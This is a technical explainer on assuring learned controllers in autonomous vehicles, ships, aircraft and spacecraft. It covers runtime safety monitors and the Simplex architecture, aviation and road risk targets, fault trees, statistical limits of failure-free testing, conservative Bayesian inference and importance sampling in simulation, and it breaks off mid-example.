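# Assurance of Learned Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles, Vessels, Aircraft and Spacecraft: Risk Quantification and Runtime Safety Monitors

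## Learned controllers and why ordinary verification does not fit them

A learned controller is a component, often a neural network, that engineers train from data or by trial and error and whose output determines how a car, ship, aircraft or spacecraft moves. A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score in practice runs. Developers use this method mostly where they cannot write the rules themselves. For example, it is very hard to state in code what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in every light, but a network can learn this from enough labelled photographs.

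Anyone putting a machine with a learned controller into service has to show beforehand that it will seldom cause harm, and to limit the damage if that judgement is wrong. Assurance covers both tasks.

### Where the learned part sits

In a controlled machine, sensors measure the situation, the controller computes a command, and actuators (brakes, rudders, thrusters) carry it out. The machine moves and the sensors measure the new situation, so each command changes the inputs the controller gets a moment later. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. They count the surroundings as part of it because other drivers respond to the machine, and wind and waves push against it.

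A control loop can use learning in perception, in control, or in both. A learned perception component turns raw sensor data into a description of the world, such as "cyclist, 20 metres ahead". A learned control policy turns such a description, or sometimes the raw data, into a command. The programme page for *Assured Autonomy*, a project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, covers perception through classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and control through policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions and keeps those that earn reward.

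A tester can count a perception component's mistakes one image at a time because each image has a right answer, but has to judge a control policy over a whole run. No single steering angle is right, and a turn that comes slightly late may be harmless or may leave a ship in a position where every later command is bad. Even the count of perception mistakes can mislead when the component is part of a control loop. Missing a cyclist in one camera frame out of thirty matters little if the system detects the cyclist in the next frame, but thirty misses in a row can kill someone, and an average over many frames may hide the difference. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) draw the general conclusion in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the system using it behaves correctly.

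An autonomous vehicle acts on an internal model of its surroundings, usually built by learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, from the standpoint of classical dependability engineering, that nobody can assure this model's accuracy. Any safeguard that relies on the same model is exposed to the same errors.

### What ordinary assurance relies on

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate four closely related terms:

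- Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements: "Did we build the system right?"
- Validation assesses whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it: "Did we build the right system?"
- Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that the system works as intended.
- Certification determines whether the system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class.

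Suppose an automatic brake is required to "stop for any adult on foot". A brake that meets this requirement passes verification, but validation would show that the requirement omits children and people in wheelchairs, who also cross roads. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds two qualifications to the idea of assurance that are important for learned parts: the confidence applies only while the system operates within its defined scope, and it must last through the system's whole life. For a vehicle, the scope is the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic its designers intend it for.

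Conventional assurance proceeds from requirements through design and development to testing and certification. At the end, engineers assemble an assurance case, a chain of reasoning that ties each claim about the system to evidence. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective DARPA contractors, illustrates the limits of this approach with two braking systems. One is a manual brake-by-wire system, in which the driver's pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes. The other brakes by itself to avoid collisions, using a camera, a trained neural network and a control component that learns how the car responds. According to Neema's slide, engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automatic one.

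For the manual brake, a reviewer can trace the requirement "pedal half down gives half the braking force" to particular lines of code, read them, and ask for tests at the extremes. Since the same short formula handles every pedal position, a few dozen tests are good evidence about the untested positions.

Ordinary verification does not carry over to the automatic brake, which a neural network controls. No line of code corresponds to "brake for pedestrians"; that behaviour is spread across the network's weights, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing by reading them. The requirement is also incomplete, because the definition of a pedestrian comes mostly from the training photographs. Two photographs that look alike to a person can produce different outputs, so passing a test on one photograph is weak evidence that the network will handle similar ones correctly. Retraining the network to fix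 one fault may change all the weights, which puts earlier test results in doubt.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for machine learning. In a 2025 revision, they hold that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence. Researchers have mathematically proved some properties of trained networks, but Hobbs and colleagues observe that the complexity of these networks often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

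Existing approaches also assume that a system stops learning once it is in service (DARPA, 2017). A developer can satisfy that assumption by freezing the weights before release, but roads, weather and traffic keep changing, so the old test results can still become out of date.

### Hazard, risk and the safe set

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car following too closely at speed. Risk combines how often a harmful event happens with how severe it is. A hazard that arises every day may carry little risk if something reliably ends it before it causes harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have accounted for every safeguard, and the decision to put a machine into service should be based on it.

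A moving machine can be unsafe before it violates any safety requirement. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall. Until the car hits the wall, it is inside what control engineers call the constraint set, which contains all states that do not themselves violate a safety requirement. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, but it can no longer stop in time. It has left the safe set, the smaller collection of states from which some available control can keep the machine inside the constraint set forever.

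The gap between the two sets is large. If the brakes can slow a car by *b* metres per second every second, a car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second), with *b* = 8, a plausible value for hard braking on a dry road, the stopping distance is roughly 125 metres. At two feet from the wall, the driver has about a seventieth of a second left. A device that waits until the constraint is nearly broken therefore acts too late. It has to act while the car is still in the safe set, more than 125 metres from the wall.

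The boundary also moves when the braking changes. If a wet road halves the braking to *b* = 4, the stopping distance doubles to 250 metres, so a car 150 metres from the wall can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safe set is meaningful only for a given controller, since its size and shape depend on what the controller does. The set also depends on the model of the machine, and they warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it.

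### Evidence before deployment and evidence in operation

Engineers can gather evidence about a learned controller during development or while it is operating. During development, they can estimate how often the controller fails, with some statistical uncertainty, by running it many times in simulation or on real hardware. They can also prove mathematically that the controller cannot do a particular thing, provided the model of the machine is correct. During operation, a runtime monitor (a component that checks the machine's state as it runs) provides evidence about the machine's current situation.

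Development evidence comes first because somebody has to decide whether to deploy at all, and monitoring cannot inform that decision in advance. Enough evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare. DARPA's announcement cited analyses estimating that physical trials alone would have to number in the millions and might take decades. It also said that simulation, as of 2017, offered very little confidence about improbable events with severe consequences. The evidence developers do collect applies only under particular conditions, such as a given operating domain, camera and set of brakes. Neema's briefing calls this "conditional evidence". For example, the stopping distance of 125 metres is correct if *b* is 8, which can only be checked by measuring it on the road during operation.

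Monitoring in turn depends on development. Developers have to choose the threshold at which the monitor acts and show that it leaves enough safety margin. They also have to determine how often the monitor misses a real danger (a missed detection) and how often it intervenes unnecessarily (a false alarm). Without these rates, the monitor's owner cannot tell how well it works.

### The basic arrangement

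Runtime assurance keeps a machine safe in operation by checking an unverified controller and overriding it when necessary. Usually, the learned controller sends its commands to a monitor instead of directly to the actuators. The monitor checks each command and the machine's current state against the limits of the safe set. If both are within the limits, the command passes through unchanged. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. This is a simpler, trusted program that only brings the machine to a safe condition, for instance by braking hard in a straight line. Some designs instead use a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe and leaves the learned controller in control.

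This design shrinks the hard verification problem to checking the monitor and the backup, which engineers can keep small. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when developers retrain the controller. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for a similar change of aim across the field, from "safe AI" back to "safe use of AI".

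Researchers still dispute how far the promise holds. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls it "separation", meaning that the safety argument rests on the checking mechanism and still holds whatever replaces the learned part. The paper argues that nobody had precisely stated the conditions for separation, and that a natural and widely used certification pattern violates them. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. If the main controller gets into danger every few minutes, the monitor will eventually miss one of those occasions.

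### Origins

The idea of using a small trusted component to guard a large untrusted one came from computer security, where a "security kernel" controls access to secret data no matter what other programs do. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could prevent physical harm and concluded that it can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission (wrong actions). Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, explains that the kernel must control every variable in the safety rule, and that the rule must hold after any sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel.

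Ammann's traffic light example shows what such a kernel adds. Standard signals already had a separate hardware unit that forced the lights into a safe state if the delay between one direction's green and a conflicting green was too short. But the unit applied the same 2.6-second minimum at every junction. Where the traffic engineer had specified 6 seconds, the unit would allow a delay of 5 seconds, while a kernel inside the controller that held the local settings would detect that the delay was too short.

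Blocking wrong actions is enough for a traffic light, which has a harmless state to fall back on. A moving vehicle can also do harm by failing to act, and an aircraft cannot simply switch off, so they need a second controller able to take over. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and others developed in the 1990s, provides one. Its original purpose, described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was to let factories and defence systems install new control software without shutting down, rather than to supervise learned controllers. The standard protection at the time, several identical computers voting on each output, made this difficult. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect because the others outvoted them, while upgrading the majority meant that a single bug could bring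 down the system.

Simplex let the versions differ, provided each kept the plant within agreed limits. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that control could improve but not degrade. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha restated it more generally in 2001, and Crenshaw (2008) summarises that version as a way of combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. A neural network poses much the same problem for the engineer as an untested upgrade, and Zheng and colleagues still build the runtime layer of their 2026 proposal on Simplex.

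DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme managed by Sandeep Neema, in August 2017. Its goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers would provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its environment changed. The briefing to contractors planned four years of work in three phases, with an autonomous surface ship as the notional test vehicle. Its illustrative targets were to limit monitoring to 10% of the machine's computing resources by the last phase, and to cut the number of physical trials needed for assurance, which it put at 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000. Software on the vehicle was also to re-evaluate the assurance case during operation, using up to 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence.

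## Setting a risk target and testing against it

To decide whether to deploy a learned controller, regulators and developers need a risk target, which is a number to compare the controller's residual risk with. They usually derive it from the level of risk that society already accepts from similar machines.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the usual numerical equivalent as a probability of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, according to the training firm Sassofia (2023).

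The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from dividing an overall objective among individual failure conditions. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This target is less extreme than it sounds because fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

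Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. *AC 25.1309-1A*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this as an inverse relationship between a failure's probability and severity. The customary limits are 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous failures, which are one class below catastrophic, and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures.

Other industries have their own scales. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for ships use four severity classes, from minor to catastrophic. Each class represents ten times the harm of the one below, so a "severe" accident is equivalent to one death and a "catastrophic" one to ten. Frequency has a tenfold scale too, so an assessor can rank risks by adding the severity and frequency index numbers. For drones, European regulators use a method called SORA, which classifies a flight by the drone's size and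 speed and the number of people underneath. It aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. European space standards class the loss of life as catastrophic and the loss of a mission as critical, one step lower.

For cars, the natural benchmark is the human driver. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Bishop and colleagues list several targets a regulator could derive from such statistics: a fixed maximum rate per mile, some fraction of the human average, or the level of the better drivers. The choice matters because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Some proposals aim for vehicles 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average. Targets can also be based on surveys. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which half the respondents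 would accept self-driving cars with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population.

These targets use different units, so they can't be compared directly. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the US road figure is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. That is roughly three times aviation's objective for all systems combined, although the road figure counts deaths and the aviation figure counts accidents.

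Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, aims to show "absence of unreasonable risk" without relying on a single number. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), who work there, describe tying residual risk to specific categories of hazard, so that a good overall average cannot hide a bad result in one category.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

The engineer who designs the brakes needs a risk target for the brakes, so engineers divide the whole-vehicle target among the vehicle's parts. They do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harmful event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Where any one of several faults is enough, the tree joins them with an OR gate, and for rare events their rates add, as MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* notes. Where two faults must occur together, the tree joins them with an AND gate,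 and the engineer multiplies the rate of one by the probability that the other occurs at the same time.

Suppose that a self-driving vehicle may cause at most one fatal collision in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. An invented tree with three branches could divide this as follows:

| Branch | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes or steering break | Single fault | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Main power fails and the spare is dead | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
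| Learned controller gives a deadly command and the monitor misses it | 7 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | Sum | 10⁻⁷ |

If a monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000, the vehicle can meet its target even when the learned controller gives such a command about once in 14,000 hours. Without the monitor, the controller could give one only about once in 14 million hours.

The multiplication is only valid if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a perception error that also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the monitor misses about 1.1% of dangerous commands instead of 0.1%, and the total rises to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumption of independence unwarranted for software. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, using several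 versions together improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

### Kodiak's risk assessment

Fault trees are well suited to component failures. A learned driving system can also crash when every component works, because it misjudges a situation. To estimate that risk, engineers can divide driving into traffic situations instead of dividing the system into components.

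Kodiak, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has published an outline of its method, which it calls probabilistic risk assessment. The account is the company's description of its own product. Smith (2024), in *Estimating Safety Risk in Autonomous Trucking using Scenario-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, traces the technique to human spaceflight and nuclear power. In a later article, which Robotics and Automation News reprinted in shortened form in June 2026, Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, names three inputs for each driving scenario:

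- exposure, or how often the truck meets the scenario;
- collision likelihood, given that it does;
- severity of the collision, if there is one.

The natural way to combine them is to multiply the three for each scenario and add up the results:

rate of severe collisions = sum over scenarios of (exposure × collision likelihood × share of collisions that are severe)

In an invented example, the truck meets a stalled vehicle in its lane once in 1,000 miles and hits it in one in a million encounters, and 30% of those collisions are severe. That contributes 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe collisions per mile. Another car cuts in front once in 10 miles and the truck hits it in one in 10 million encounters, with 2% of those collisions severe, which contributes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Cut-ins cause ten times as many collisions as stalled vehicles but fewer severe ones, so an engineer who looked only at total collisions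 would work on the wrong problem first.

The assessment produces an expected collision rate for each severity class, with its uncertainty, and ranks the scenarios and failure modes that contribute most. Kodiak compares the rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions and updates its estimates using Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Smith writes that a lack of evidence counts against the truck, which pushes engineers to test scenarios that have had little testing.

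The sum covers only scenarios that somebody has listed. To find others, Kodiak built a tool called BreakPoint, which feeds realistic errors into the signals of the simulated driving system and searches for errors that cause a crash. In one case it found that perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on industrial sites. Smith estimates that this situation would occur once in tens of thousands of miles of real driving. Simulation found it without that driving, but the fatal accidents that matter most are thousands of times rarer, since human drivers in the US cover about 90 million miles per death. Kodiak has published neither the resulting risk figures nor the assumptions behind them, so outsiders cannot check how close its trucks come to the human benchmark.

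### What failure-free testing shows

The most direct evidence about a rate is to run the machine and count failures. Suppose harmful failures occur at random with a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*λn*). If a test of *n* hours passes without a failure, any rate for which this probability is below 5% is hard to reconcile with the result. The boundary lies where

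e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free hours is about 3/*n*. To demonstrate aviation's target catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 340 years.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND, makes the calculation for road vehicles. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive around the clock at 25 miles per hour for twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. One death would raise the bound from 3/*n*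 to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a vehicle worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This does not mean the vehicle has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the vehicle was safe.

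The 3/*n* rule also explains why splitting a target is appealing. In the invented fault tree, showing that the learned controller meets its target of 7 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes about 43,000 failure-free hours, compared with 30 million for the whole vehicle. Showing that the monitor misses no more than one dangerous situation in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such situations without a miss. But neither test shows that the controller and monitor fail independently, and Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular vehicle it guards.

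### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing and consider the obvious ways around them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, starts with a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one copy would run for 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

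One way around this is to fix each bug as it appears, track how the failure rate falls and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as its testers removed six bugs. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does, the target corresponds to fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. On the projected trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Rarer bugs take longer to find, so the last few would take up almost all of the testing time.

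Faster testing helps only where the real system receives inputs slowly. A system that receives one input a month could be tested on a lifetime of inputs in days, but vehicle controllers run many times a second. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this and added that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up and the program that judges each result are correct.

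In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand (the prior) with the test result. They showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failure. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and claiming an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

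Littlewood and Strigini examined other kinds of evidence that might justify such a belief and found each too weak by itself. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so even ten successes leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining these sources raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

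The limit depends on the system, the testing budget and what engineers already know about similar systems. In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that the argument sets a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Western aviation regulators responded to the difficulty by accepting compliance with development guidelines for software instead of asking for a statistical demonstration.

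### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing has to rely on prior belief, that belief needs scrutiny. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail, so analysts often choose one that is mathematically convenient. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that prior.

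Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the mathematics finds the least favourable prior that fits. In the version for cars by Zhao and colleagues, *X* is the unknown probability of a fatality per mile, and the assessor makes two statements:

- With confidence *θ*, *X* is no greater than *ε*, the level the engineers were aiming for.
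- *X* cannot be lower than some floor, for example 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that *X* is at most *p*, a less demanding level than *ε*. When there have been no fatalities, the least favourable prior puts all of the confidence *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst value that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining doubt, 1 − *θ*, just above *p*. A vehicle there fails the claim by the smallest possible margin, so failure-free miles are the least able to expose it. After *n* such miles, Bayes' theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the confidence in the claim:

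confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of miles needed to reach confidence *c* gives, to a close approximation,

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *ε* at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the goal has been met needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

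The method needs less driving because much of the confidence comes from the prior. The 69 million miles raise confidence from 90% to 95%, which roughly doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The rest comes from the belief, held before any road test, that the car is very probably 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on simulation and on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify conventionally. They also propose checking how many similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers believed, but little such record exists for a new kind of learned controller. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than *ε*, however long the test.

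CBI requires many more miles of driving once failures occur. In an example with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues find that it requires about 79 billion miles, while other statistical methods require 5 to 6.4 billion. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) calls the method "brittle" because one or two accidents can make its predictions too pessimistic to use. Popov, who works at the same university as several of the method's developers, also disputes that it is always conservative. CBI assumes one accident rate for all driving, although rain and darkness change the rate. In an example without accidents, a model with a separate rate for each driving condition gave a slightly more pessimistic answer than CBI.

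Poor records can cause a similar error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that makes two false alarms and misses two detections in 50,000 decisions. A coarse log would record these only as four failures. They prove bounds for logs with and without failure types, and find that claims based on coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

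### Software updates and new operating domains

All these calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, but developers release new software every few weeks or months and expand into new cities. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would collect about 4 million miles between monthly releases. Under that rule, even with no deaths, the 3/*n* bound would never fall below 7 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, about 66 times the human rate.

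This strictness is justified because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, a faulty repair can make a system worse by any amount, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time afterwards. It is also hard to argue that retraining a network changed only one behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts that each change may invalidate earlier evidence, and proposes claims that compare the new version with the old, supported by repeated tests and monitoring in service.

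Zhao and colleagues calculate how much driving such comparisons require. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The developer now wants to make the same claim for version B, or for the same car in a second city. If the developer is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the developer is 99% confident, B needs 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed.

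That last result follows from the assessor's stated beliefs, although it looks absurd. The 20% doubt includes the possibility that A is excellent and B is poor, and no number of good miles with A can count against that. An extremely long record for A eventually weakens the case for B, because it fits this possibility increasingly well. The assessor has also only compared B with A, without stating anything directly about B's own quality.

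*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds a statement of confidence that the new context is no worse than the old one. Its example is a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim to be supported is that the failure probability in summer is at most one in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in this claim is 84.4% without the winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios added. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds very little. The 90% figure is a judgement that the weather statistics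 support but do not determine. The method also assumes that the software has not changed.

Popov's separate rates for each driving condition are another way to carry evidence over. The overall accident rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the share of miles driven in each condition. A developer entering a rainy city can keep the measured rate for rain and increase rain's share of the miles. The calculation can also reveal a deterioration that a simple mileage count would miss. Popov's example has five driving conditions, with deliberately high accident rates. One car was expected to drive 10% of its miles in the most dangerous condition, but drives 45 of its first 100 miles there, without an accident. Calculated from Popov's numbers, the car's estimated accident rate rises from 2.3 to 3.0 per 1,000 miles because, although the estimate for each condition falls slightly, the car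 drives a much larger share of its miles than expected in the most dangerous one.

Developers can also limit a safety claim to a small fleet and a short period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification may amount to about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. Those tests cannot support a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type, but together with confidence from the development process, they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass safely, the added experience supports a claim about the next six.

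Bishop and colleagues turn this practice into a calculation for self-driving vehicles. They work out how much further a fleet can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, and call this distance the "confidence horizon". Their method uses CBI, but the 1993 formula for an observer without prior knowledge shows the principle. After 9 million miles without an accident, the probability of another million without one is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the agreed limit is 10%, the confidence horizon is therefore a million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a month would reach it in a month, or in about two weeks if the operator doubled the fleet.

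## Estimating rare failures in simulation

Simulation allows far more test runs than road testing does. A computer can run thousands of copies of a scenario at once, repeat a dangerous one exactly and crash the simulated vehicle without hurting anyone. But a good controller gets through almost every randomly chosen run without trouble. Engineers therefore bias the simulation towards failures, and they have to correct for that bias if they want to estimate the probability of failure.

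### Three tasks and a model of disturbances

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification is the search for any failure at all.
- Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failure with the highest probability of occurring in operation.
- Failure probability estimation is the calculation of how often the system fails overall.

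Only a failure probability can be compared with a risk target. Falsification alone is very useful for fixing bugs, and Kodiak uses its BreakPoint tool this way. But one failure shows only that the probability is not zero, and a search that finds nothing does not show that it is small. Proving that no failure exists takes formal methods, which analyse a mathematical model of the system instead of sampling its behaviour.

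All three tasks start from disturbances, meaning everything in the simulated world that the controller does not choose, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or another driver's braking. The letter *x* stands for all the disturbances in one run. This can be a long list: a run of 200 time steps with noise on six measurements has 1,200 numbers. The disturbance model *p*(*x*) gives the probability of each *x* in real operation, and engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement. If *I*(*x*) is 1 when the run ends in failure and 0 when it does not, the failure probability is

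*P* = sum over all *x* of *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*).

The failure distribution, *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*)/*P*, contains only the disturbances that cause a failure and keeps their relative probabilities. Samples from it would include each way of failing as often as it occurs among real failures, and its peak is the most likely failure. Most search methods also need a measure of how close a run came to failing. Corso and colleagues name the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicle and anything it might hit, as a common choice.

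### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest way to estimate *P* is to draw *n* disturbances from *p*(*x*), simulate each one and divide the number of failures by *n*. The standard error of this estimate is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). When failures are rare, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by *P*) is about 1/√(*nP*), where *nP* is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the failure probability is one in a million.

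Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) ran simulations on this scale to obtain reference data for *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their simulated moon lander missed its landing pad with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Collecting 1,000 misses took 2 billion runs of a simple simulator, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. A more realistic simulation of a truck, described below, took 26 hours for 2,000 runs. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 150 years.

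### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more failures out of each run by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

*P* = sum of *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*) = sum of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*).

To estimate the right-hand side, the tester draws runs from *q*, adds up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the runs that fail, and divides by the total number of runs. If *q* makes a disturbance 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure that disturbance causes counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as *q* can produce every disturbance that could cause a failure.

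In an invented example, a truck meets three kinds of cut-in by other cars:

| Kind of cut-in | Real share of cut-ins | Chance of a crash | Contribution to *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9998 | 0 | 0 |
| Very close | 0.0001 | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Close, then braking | 0.0001 | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

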